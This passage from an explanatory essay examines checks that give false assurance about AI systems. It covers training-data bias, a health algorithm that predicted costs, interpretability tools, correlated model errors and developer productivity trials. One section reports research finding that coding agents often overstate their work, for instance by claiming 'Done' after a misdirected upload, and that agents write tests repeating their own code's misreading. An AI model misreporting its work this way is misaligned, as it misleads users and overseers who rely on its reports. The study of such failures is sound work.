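The labels, which are the answers the model learns to reproduce, may also be skewed. If the labels are managers' ratings, and managers rated women lower than men for the same work, the model will learn to do the same. Deleting each person's sex from the records may not prevent this, because the model can infer sex from other details, such as membership of a women's football team. According to Rogers, in *PSU study*, Amazon abandoned a hiring tool in 2018 after discovering that it favoured men, a bias that came from the company's own past data.

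Finally, the company may not be able to measure what it wants to predict. It wants people who will do the job well, but it has a record of who stayed for two years, so it trains the model to predict that instead. An excellent employee who left sooner to care for a parent then counts as a failure. Researchers call such a stand-in measure a proxy. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of policing algorithms, which predict recorded crime. The amount of crime recorded in a group depends partly on how closely the police watch that group.

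### Why the test score misses it

Developers usually make a test set by setting aside a random part of their data. The test set then contains the same mix of people as the training data, and its labels come from the same source and rely on the same proxy.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 cases, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. The model gets 96% of group A right, which is 864 cases, and 60% of group B, which is 60 cases. Its overall accuracy is 924 out of 1,000, or 92.4%. In general:

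overall accuracy = (share of A × accuracy on A) + (share of B × accuracy on B)

If the application's users come equally from both groups, the same model is right only 78% of the time. If nine in ten users come from group B, it is right 63.6% of the time. Only the mix of people differs across the three cases.

Overall accuracy can also stay the same when a model gets worse for one group. Suppose a new version is right about 97% of group A and 51% of group B. It makes many more mistakes about group B than the previous version did, but its overall accuracy is still 92.4%, so a developer who compares the versions by that figure will see no difference.

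The builder can find this gap by calculating accuracy for each group, provided the builder knows which group each case belongs to and has enough cases. The model got 60 of 100 group B cases right, so its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 69%. If there were only 20 group B cases and the model got 12 right, the range would be about 39% to 78%.

Scoring a model separately for each group doesn't reveal skewed labels, however. Suppose the hiring data include 100 women, 50 of whom were good at the job, but managers gave good ratings to only 30 of those 50 and to none of the others. A model that reproduces every rating will score 100% on women, even though it would turn away 20 of the 50 good employees. If managers rated men accurately, the model could score 100% on men as well. Comparing the two scores would then show no bias, because they measure how often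 the model agrees with the managers rather than how well it identifies good employees.

### A health algorithm that predicted costs

Obermeyer and colleagues found a case of this kind in an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict the cost of their care in the next year. Patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the extra care, and doctors considered the rest of the top 45%.

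Researchers can rarely examine a commercial algorithm closely, but here they had its inputs, its scores and what happened to the patients afterwards. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm looked fair when judged by cost. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, later care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

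The algorithm forecast costs accurately but underestimated how much care Black patients needed. At the score where patients automatically qualified, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. This happened because the care of Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to getting care and patients' relationships with doctors both contribute to this difference. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at that point. This raised the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

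The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
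| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models identified both expensive patients and sick ones reasonably well, but the choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients. A team that compared the models by how well they predicted cost would have chosen the first. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how accurately they predicted cost, so its comparison could not have exposed the problem either.

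Doctors, who could see more about each patient, corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The original choice of cost was understandable, since sicker people generally cost more to treat. Recognising where cost was a poor measure of illness required knowledge of how patients get care, which tests against the cost data could not provide.

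### Looking at the data

Companies could also show people the training data and let them judge it. Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025), in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, tested whether ordinary people notice a skew in the data. They ran three online experiments with 769 people in total, using 12 versions of a prototype that supposedly recognised emotions in faces. Participants saw images from the training data and said whether they thought the system treated every racial group equally.

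Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes three experiments. In the first, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black, so a model could learn to treat race as a sign of emotion. The second left groups out, for example by showing only white faces for both emotions. The third had five versions: happy white and sad Black faces, happy Black and sad white faces, only white faces, only Black faces, and a set in which race and emotion were unrelated. Most participants in the first two experiments were white, while the third had equal numbers of Black and white participants.

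In all three experiments, most people did not notice bias in the training data. In the third, Black participants were more likely than white participants to notice it, though often only when the unhappy faces were Black. People mainly judged the system by its results. When it read white faces correctly and misread Black ones, they considered it biased, regardless of the training data.

Sundar told Rogers that participants thought the system was simply doing its job of telling happy faces from sad ones. He attributes this to a belief that machines are objective. Alternatively, some participants may have seen the pattern but not known that a model could learn from it. The researchers asked how the system treated people, and participants needed some idea of how training works to answer that from a set of photographs. In either case, seeing the data did not alert them to the bias.

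People can sensibly judge a system by its results if they see enough of them. But a white user who tries the system on her own face and her family's may never see it fail. People whom the training data represented badly are the most likely to encounter its errors, and the builder may not be one of them.

### When reassuring cues make trust warranted

People do respond to some information about training data. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, showed 430 people a similar prototype and told them that volunteers had labelled its nearly 10,000 training images. Participants saw a sample of these images with either all the labels right or half of them wrong. Some then saw the system classify two white and two Black faces, either all correctly or with both Black faces wrong, while others saw no results.

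Correct labels led people to rate the data about 3 points more credible on a seven-point scale, and people who found the data credible trusted the system more. Seeing biased results removed part of this effect. Among people who saw no results, confidence in the system's competence ranged from 3.4 for those who found the data least credible to 5.6 for those who found it most credible. Among those who saw the biased results, confidence was about 3.6 however credible they found the data.

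Yet even after seeing the system get every Black face wrong, people were more willing to act on its judgements if the labels had looked accurate. The estimated effect was between 1.4 and 1.8 points. Chen and Sundar suggest that participants may have dismissed two errors as a one-off. Another possible explanation is that their measure of confidence in the system's competence used only negatively worded statements with reversed scores, so the result for competence may reflect distrust more than trust. The biased results may have made people warier of the system without making them much less inclined to use it.

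In an experiment with 597 people, *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) found that signs of racial diversity in the training data, or among the people who labelled it, led participants to expect a fairer system and to trust it more.

Whether that trust is warranted depends on whether participants would have trusted a worse model less. Accurate labels partly justify trust, because wrong labels tend to make a model worse and participants noticed them at once. But a builder can choose which sample to display, and accurate labels don't show that a model treats groups equally, since every label in the confounded set of faces could be correct.

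A diversity figure for training data is weak evidence that a model treats groups equally. Suppose a training set has 500 white faces, all happy, and 500 Black faces, all sad. The builder can truthfully report that half of the faces are Black, and the model may still learn to read sadness from race. The figure would be the same if the emotions were balanced within each group, so it gives users no reason to expect equal treatment. The model's accuracy for each group would be a better cue, provided the builder measured it on correctly labelled faces where race and emotion aren't linked, because it would fall if the model got worse for one group.

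Chen and Sundar cite research by Anik and Bunt in which showing people the demographics of the training data helped them identify biases. A table that counts sad faces by race might reveal a bias that people missed when looking at a page of photographs, but only if someone thinks to make the table.

### How practitioners look for bias

People who train models know that the data can be biased, but many have no systematic way of finding out. Law, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Tools for Semi-Automated Detection of Machine Learning Biases*, interviewed 11 of them at a large technology company. Two described spot-checking the model based on a hunch or their knowledge of the field, which can only find biases that somebody already suspects. "Typically, we just don't know," one interviewee said of the other biases.

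Five of the 11 had trouble finding out which group each case belonged to. One worked on turning videos of people into 3D, and nobody had recorded the skin colour of the people in them. Another, who sorted customers into market segments, tried two suppliers of demographic data, but spot checks showed that much of the data was wrong. This person also worried about customers' privacy. Without this information, a builder can't calculate accuracy for each group and has only an overall figure like the 92.4%.

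Smaller organisations have the same difficulties and less money. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people, mostly at startups and other companies outside the largest technology firms. Eleven were seriously concerned about releasing a biased model. The usual remedy was to collect more varied data, but they had no systematic way to decide which kinds of variety mattered. One startup, whose data were mostly videos of dogs, found that its model could get unpredictably worse each time it was trained on new data. The startup couldn't afford to train a model several times and keep the best version, as large companies often do. It therefore added new kinds of data only when users' needs required it. Hopkins and Booth warn that this policy can prolong a bias in a released product.

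When training and test images come from the same devices, the test score is a better estimate of how the model will do on similar images, but any type of patient missing from the training images is also missing from the test. An executive at a medical diagnostics startup nevertheless believed that using the same devices protected the company from blind spots. The executive also argued that partnerships with insurers were making the data more representative, and those may have helped.

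Five interviewees relied on a person to catch the model's errors. Doctors had that role in Obermeyer and colleagues' research, but they barely changed who received extra care. A doctor can overrule a score that looks wrong for one patient, but has no obvious reason to suspect that scores are slightly too low for thousands of patients.

Both sets of interviews are several years old, and practice may be less careful than interviewees describe. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), a more recent interview study of mostly small and medium-sized teams, warns that volunteers may be unusually interested in fairness and may overstate what they do about it.

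### Building on someone else's model

Many developers now build applications by writing instructions for a general-purpose model that another company trained, so they have no training data to inspect and no test set held back from it. Bias in that data can still reach their applications. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on such models, concludes that they acquire biases from their training data and can pass them on, but that researchers poorly understand the sources and effects of these biases.

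*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls this inheritance "bias transfer" and describes it mainly in models that a builder has trained further for a particular task. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) studied the more common case, in which the builder only writes a prompt, and found that biases can carry over from the original model here too. They also tried several kinds of prompt meant to reduce bias, but none worked consistently across models, tasks and demographic groups. A builder therefore can't assume that telling a model to treat everyone fairly will make it do so.

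The amount of bias in the original model doesn't reliably predict the amount in the application. *From Global to Local* (2025) examined versions of CLIP, a model that connects images with text, before and after developers adapted them to new tasks. A version that did comparatively well for a demographic group before adaptation did not always do so afterwards. One explanation is that different versions become alike when developers adapt them to the same language model. This result concerns only one family of image models, but it is consistent with the finding that applications can inherit biases. How much of a bias remains depends on what the developer does with the model, so an application may still be unfair even if the supplier's model scored well on a bias test.

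### What documentation discloses

*Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), a paper on using AI to mark written test answers, says that anyone who uses a language model is responsible for finding out where its training data came from and whether anyone cleaned it for bias. Most people who build with these models have no way to find this out. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even outside evaluators of the leading companies' models rarely, if ever, get access to training data.

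Builders must therefore rely on what companies publish. One common form is the model card, which briefly describes a model, its intended uses and its limits. Liang and colleagues analyzed 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found that only 44.2% of models had a card (cited in Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*).

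The largest companies also disclose little about their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they make public. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before, although new questions and newly added companies may account for some of the fall. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the least disclosed topics. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used, so a builder can't tell how much of a published test score reflects questions the model had already seen.

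The EU's AI Act now requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, collects and grades these summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but don't have one. Of the 64 summaries the group has graded, those for a few small open models did best. The summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the one for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 received a C and a D+.

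None of the 38 summaries that the group had graded by August named the specific websites that the company had collected text from, although the official template asks for them. Most mentioned Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without giving the version, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The grades measure how well a summary serves people who want to enforce their rights, such as copyright holders, because serving them is the law's stated purpose. A builder looking for bias has different questions, and even a summary with top marks might not answer them.

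Fuller disclosure might not help much either. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) does not call for companies to reveal their training data, partly because nobody yet has a clear way to interpret it. The builder of a drug tool could not learn from a list of ten million websites which interactions the model gets wrong. But simpler facts could help builders decide where to test. If the builder of a menu app knew that Thai made up a tiny fraction of the training text, he would have good reason to pay a Thai speaker to test the app before release. The transparency index includes a request for companies to break down their training data by language.

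Builders can also test their application's outputs for bias without seeing any training data. *LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) presents free software that collects a model's answers to prompts from the builder's application and measures them for bias. One type of measurement compares the answers to prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as the same question about a man and about a woman.

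Comparing a model's answers across groups can reveal unequal treatment, but only of groups that the builder thinks to compare. It can also miss bias when the right answer differs between groups. Suppose women need a lower dose of a certain sleeping pill than men, and the model learned mostly from studies of men. It might recommend the men's dose to everyone, and the comparison would find no difference.

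## Checks that give false assurance

A check is good evidence about an application only if a faulty application would have produced a different result. Pressing the test button on many smoke alarms shows that the battery and siren work, but the siren would still sound if the sensor were dead. Builders who use AI models rely on several checks with the same weakness.

### Tools that explain a model

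Interpretability tools are programs that show, usually in charts, how a model uses its inputs. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how data scientists use two of these tools. They asked six data scientists what tends to go wrong in their work, then planted some of those problems in 1994 US census data. They trained models on this data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

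Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and a model while the researchers watched. Six worked with a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so a chart can show each curve. The other five used SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction when the model is too complex to read.

To plant one fault, the researchers replaced the real age with 38, the average, for 10% of the people with high incomes. Some data scientists fill in missing values this way. The chart of age then had a spike at 38, which four of the 11 participants questioned. Three noticed that two inputs recorded the same information about education, and three noticed that the bands for working hours were arbitrary. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category. These counts are generous,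 because the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

Some noticed the odd spike but explained it away. One said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it," and decided that the spike made sense. Others trusted the tools because they were public and popular, which had no bearing on whether this particular model was sound.

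Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw the real charts, and the rest saw charts with the labels rearranged to make the least important inputs look most important. The second group had less confidence in the model, but did not rate it as significantly less ready for release. Across both groups, about two-thirds thought it was ready, and at most 6% could accurately say what the scores on any of the charts meant. More experienced participants were less willing to release it.

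The similar ratings don't prove that people ignored the charts, because rearranging the labels didn't change the model's accuracy, and some participants said they had relied on its performance figures. But a nonsensical explanation was a good reason to investigate before release, and few participants mentioned any suspicion.

In a later study, *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do better with such tools than without them. They gave 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a similar version of the census data and a model trained on it. The 25 people without a ready-made tool, who had to make any charts themselves, took about 20 minutes on average and got 59% right. The four groups with tools took three to five minutes and got 41% to 44% right. Two of those groups had interactive tools, which the researchers had hoped would make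 people think harder. These groups reported more effort than the groups with plain charts but did no better.

The questions put the tools at a disadvantage, because some of the wrong answers were meant to tempt anyone who only glanced at a chart. People without a tool could also open hints, and at least one hint contained the kind of chart the other groups saw from the start. The experiment therefore suggests that people learn less from a chart they are given than from one they have to look for, but it doesn't show that the charts were useless.

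### Whether trust requires understanding the model

A better tool for understanding a model's internals might help, but Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that such understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting the model. Like Jacovi and colleagues, Shen thinks of trust in terms of a contract. A model's behavior in the cases the contract covers determines whether it meets the contract. Anyone who can run the model on any case they choose can measure this without knowing how the model works. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines in this way.

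Shen thinks that understanding a complex model's internals is not sufficient either, though reading a very simple model may be enough. Programmers run large programs to find out whether they work, even after reading the code carefully, and in medicine, a drug needs trials as well as a theory of why it should help.

Shen therefore proposes that developers collect "behavior certificates", which pair evidence with the conclusion it supports about the model's behaviour. A good certificate is easy to understand and relevant to the contract, and its conclusion doesn't go beyond its evidence. For example, a high score on patients from hospital A supports a conclusion about that hospital's patients. Developers of early medical models wrongly concluded that the models would also work at hospital B.

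The weak point in this argument is that people who can run any case may still not know which cases to run. The programmer with the drug tool could run his model as often as he liked, but he didn't know which drugs to ask about. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that a test can reveal a fault, but passing a finite number of tests can't prove there are none.

Looking inside a model can help people work out what to test. Shen gives the example of an image model that relies on spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. Anyone who learns this knows to try a picture of a spoon without sauce. Similarly, anyone who takes the chart seriously can see the problem in the spike at 38. The model's test score would not reveal it, because a test set taken from the same data would probably contain the same false ages. A data scientist could also find the spike by running the model on imaginary people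 who differ only in age, but she would have to think of doing so.

Lee, Liu and colleagues develop this reply in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026). They argue that interpretability can expose faulty mechanisms and predict failures before they happen, as long as it makes claims that a test could prove wrong. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) likewise calls for grading interpretation methods by the strength of the evidence they provide. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) mentions one possible standard, noting that researchers judge explanations by how accurately people can use them to forecast a model's behaviour.

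This reply is convincing, but much of Shen's argument still holds. An explanation suggests where a model might fail, but someone still has to test the model on those cases to find out whether it does. The participants who accepted the spike at 38 stopped checking once they had the explanation.

### Tests written by the model that wrote the code

A software test typically checks a program's behaviour by running a small part of it on a chosen input and comparing the result with the expected one. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers, some of whom treated passing tests as proof that code was correct. A pass is evidence of correctness, but how strong that evidence is depends on where the expected result came from.

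Suppose the owner of a hair salon asks a coding agent for a booking page with "free cancellation within 24 hours". She means within 24 hours of booking. The agent instead writes code that lets customers cancel free until 24 hours before the appointment. It also writes a test in which a customer who booked a month ago cancels two days before her appointment, and the expected charge is zero. The test passes because the agent based both the code and the expected result on the same misreading.

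Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, argue that tests are not independent evidence when AI writes both the tests and the code. Developers rarely write tests before they prompt an AI tool, so the tool usually writes the tests along with the code. The user then has to check whether the tests capture what she wanted, which is no less work than checking the code. Wang and colleagues did not test this argument experimentally or measure how often such tests repeat a mistake in the code.

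Tests of this kind can still catch crashes and reveal when a later change has broken something that used to work. But they are not easy to review. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers recognised only about half of the incorrect assertions a model had written, and an assertion is much like the expected result in a test.

A test can also be too narrow to support the conclusion someone draws from it. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that repaired a plugin, a small program that runs inside a larger one. The agent tested whether the plugin would start, using a simplified stand-in for part of the larger program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user the plugin should start normally. When the user tried the plugin in the real program, it hung.

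### Agreement between models

One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study asked another model for a second opinion. The more often two models make the same mistakes, the less confidence their agreement deserves.

Suppose two models answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each gets 900 right. If their errors are independent, a mistake by one doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong too. Both are then right on 810 questions (90% of 90%) and both wrong on 10 (10% of 10%). Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must match, so the models agree on 820 questions and are right on 810 of those, or 98.8%. The table adds two cases in which their errors overlap more.

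| Overlap of errors | Both right | Both wrong | Models agree | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 810 | 10 | 820 | 98.8% |
| Half of each model's errors shared | 850 | 50 | 900 | 94.4% |
| All errors shared | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 90.0% |

In the last case the models always agree, so agreement adds nothing to what a single model's answer already told the user. In general, if each model is wrong at rate e and both are wrong together at rate s:

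accuracy when they agree = (1 − 2e + s) ÷ (1 − 2e + 2s)

A user who sees two models agree can't tell from their answers which row of the table applies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that connects s with the correlation between the models' errors. When both models have the same error rate, it becomes:

s = e² + correlation × e × (1 − e)

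*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured such correlations for nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between the errors of two models was 0.39. In the example above, an answer the models agreed on would then be right 94.9% of the time, close to the figure for models that share half of their errors.

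Adding more models helped little. Kohli calculates that the nine votes contained about as much information as two independent ones. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those answers were right. Unanimous answers from nine independent models of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Human judges also disagreed on some of the items, so a few of the models' "errors" are debatable.

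Two models often choose the same wrong answer even when a question has several, so their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right than it would be if they erred independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

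Models' errors can overlap even more in a specialised field. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but someone who doesn't know the law can't tell which one.

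Newer models share errors too. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, every model failed on the same 17, so no vote among them could have got those problems right. Seventeen is about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict, although it is too few for a precise estimate.

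Choosing models from different families, meaning different developers or designs, may give builders little protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs from 15 models whose inner workings researchers can inspect, and read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. By one method of reading them, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But both models still accepted 8.9% of the false claims in pairs from different families, compared with 9.8% in pairs from the same family. By another method, pairs from different families did slightly worse. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family.

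Getting the same answer from a model repeatedly is weak evidence that the answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which older OpenAI models answered each question 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of difficult science questions, and that answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. A smaller, less consistent version of the model was about as accurate overall, but was wrong on 36% of the questions it answered that consistently.

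Gorbett and colleagues found a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers, which could help a builder who lacks domain knowledge. The builder gives both models a statement and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, both must be wrong about one of them. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their written answers. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, which looks the same as agreement on the truth.

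### An agent's report of its own work

A coding agent usually ends a task by describing what it has done, and someone who can't read the code may have little else to judge the work by.

Yang and colleagues compared agents' reports with records of the agents' work, using a public collection of real sessions that developers had agreed to log. The records include the commands an agent ran and their results. The researchers took one report from each of 435 randomly sampled sessions. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the records up to that point, and another verified the judgements. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. They did not call a claim unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test.

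Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The detection results imply that about one in five of the 2,356 claims in that part of the study was unfaithful. The sample comes from public projects whose developers chose to log their sessions, so the rate could differ inside companies. Some claims remained undecided because the records were incomplete.

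Yang and colleagues examined what these claims look like in a separate set of 339, in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent had admitted the problem. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing real work. One agent combined two sets of changes, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, which tests run before the upload could not detect. Another reported that a website was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version.

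In these cases, users needed another 4.3 messages on average to sort out the problem. The set contains only problems that a user noticed and the agent admitted, so it may undercount subtler errors.

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the records. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. About 97% of the claims that FaithDetector did not flag were faithful, compared with roughly 80% of all claims.

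FaithDetector is also a model judging another model's work, so the two could share errors. But it has evidence beyond the agent's own account, because the records include the output of commands the agent ran. Yang and colleagues warn that their own labels may share some of the detector's errors, and recommend using the detector to support human review. FaithDetector also can't detect whether the agent did the right job. For example, the agent that built the salon's booking page could truthfully report that all its tests had passed, and that claim would match the records.

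## What developers believe about their AI tools and what measurements show

Programmers discover some of their AI tools' mistakes quickly, because faulty code often fails to run. But running the code doesn't show how long the work would have taken without AI, or whether the code is secure. Researchers have found that developers overestimate both how much time AI saves them and how secure the resulting code is.

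### What developers say

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. In 2025, 33% of respondents said they trusted the accuracy of AI tools and 46% said they distrusted it. The company has also published slightly different trust figures for that year. *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports 29%, down from 40% in earlier years, and *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports 31%.

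The 2026 survey report gives the new figure as 87% and describes this as a huge increase. But the two years aren't comparable, because the question changed. In 2025 respondents placed themselves on a scale from trust to distrust, while the 14,304 people who answered in 2026 chose one of six statements.

| Statement chosen in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
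| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% is the combined share for all statements that begin "I trust it". A developer who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 and checked everything it wrote could have chosen the first of these statements in 2026 without changing her mind. That statement also describes very little trust, because a developer who verifies each output before using it loses only some time when one is wrong.

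Developers' general attitude to AI tools seems to have changed much less. The share who viewed the tools favourably was 60% in 2025 and 62% in 2026. Their reported uses of AI also fit conditional trust. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% used it to generate code in areas they already knew, but only 20% to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

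### Beliefs about speed

METR, a non-profit that studies AI capabilities, ran a randomised trial to compare how much time developers believed AI saved them with how long their tasks took. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI* (2025) followed 16 experienced open-source developers through 246 tasks on their own projects. The developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use it. The developers recorded their screens, reported the time they spent, and afterwards estimated how much time AI had saved them.

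The developers forecast that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

The 19% figure still circulates as news, for example in Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026) ("Writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19%"), but it was measured with tools from the first half of 2025, such as Cursor Pro and Claude. It is weak evidence of how today's tools affect developers' speed. The more lasting result is that experienced developers, working on code they knew well, were wrong about whether a tool was helping them, and stayed wrong after using it. A developer does each task only once, so she can't compare her time with the tool to her time without it. She is in much the same position as the students who argued with a chatbot and never learned the right answers.

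An older experiment by Vaithilingam and colleagues had a similar result. Most participants preferred the coding assistant Copilot even though it did not improve their speed or success (cited in Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*).

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust its results. METR (2026) published the raw estimates as changes in working time, so a minus sign means AI made people faster.

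| Developers | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR calls the second figure "a speedup of -18%", which readers could easily mistake for a slowdown, and secondary accounts of the update contradict one another. METR thinks AI probably did speed these developers up, but both later intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference.

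The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred some people. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran also found it hard to say how long the task had taken.

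METR concludes that the later estimates probably understate the benefit, because the missing tasks are the ones where developers expected AI to help most. That is plausible, but it depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI helps most. In the first trial, they badly misjudged the average gain. They may still be able to rank tasks correctly if their errors are similar from task to task.

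METR has since tried cheaper methods. Its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 records of work by seven METR technical staff with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times the time people actually spent, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound and puts the true productivity gain substantially lower. One likely reason is that people give an agent many tasks they would never have bothered to do by hand.

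In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers that asked separately about the speed and the value of their work. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and is confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample isn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

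The best recent measurement uses work records rather than anyone's estimates. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Both coding assistants and agents made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise as much. With agents, delays in code review, where a colleague reads a change before it goes into the product, held back part of the gain. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent more changes back for revision.

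A developer can honestly overestimate how much time AI saves because she sees the code appear in minutes, while some of the work falls on whoever has to review it. The belief that AI speeds up coding was wrong for METR's developers in early 2025 but is now probably right on average, though the size of the gain is still easy to exaggerate.

### Beliefs about security

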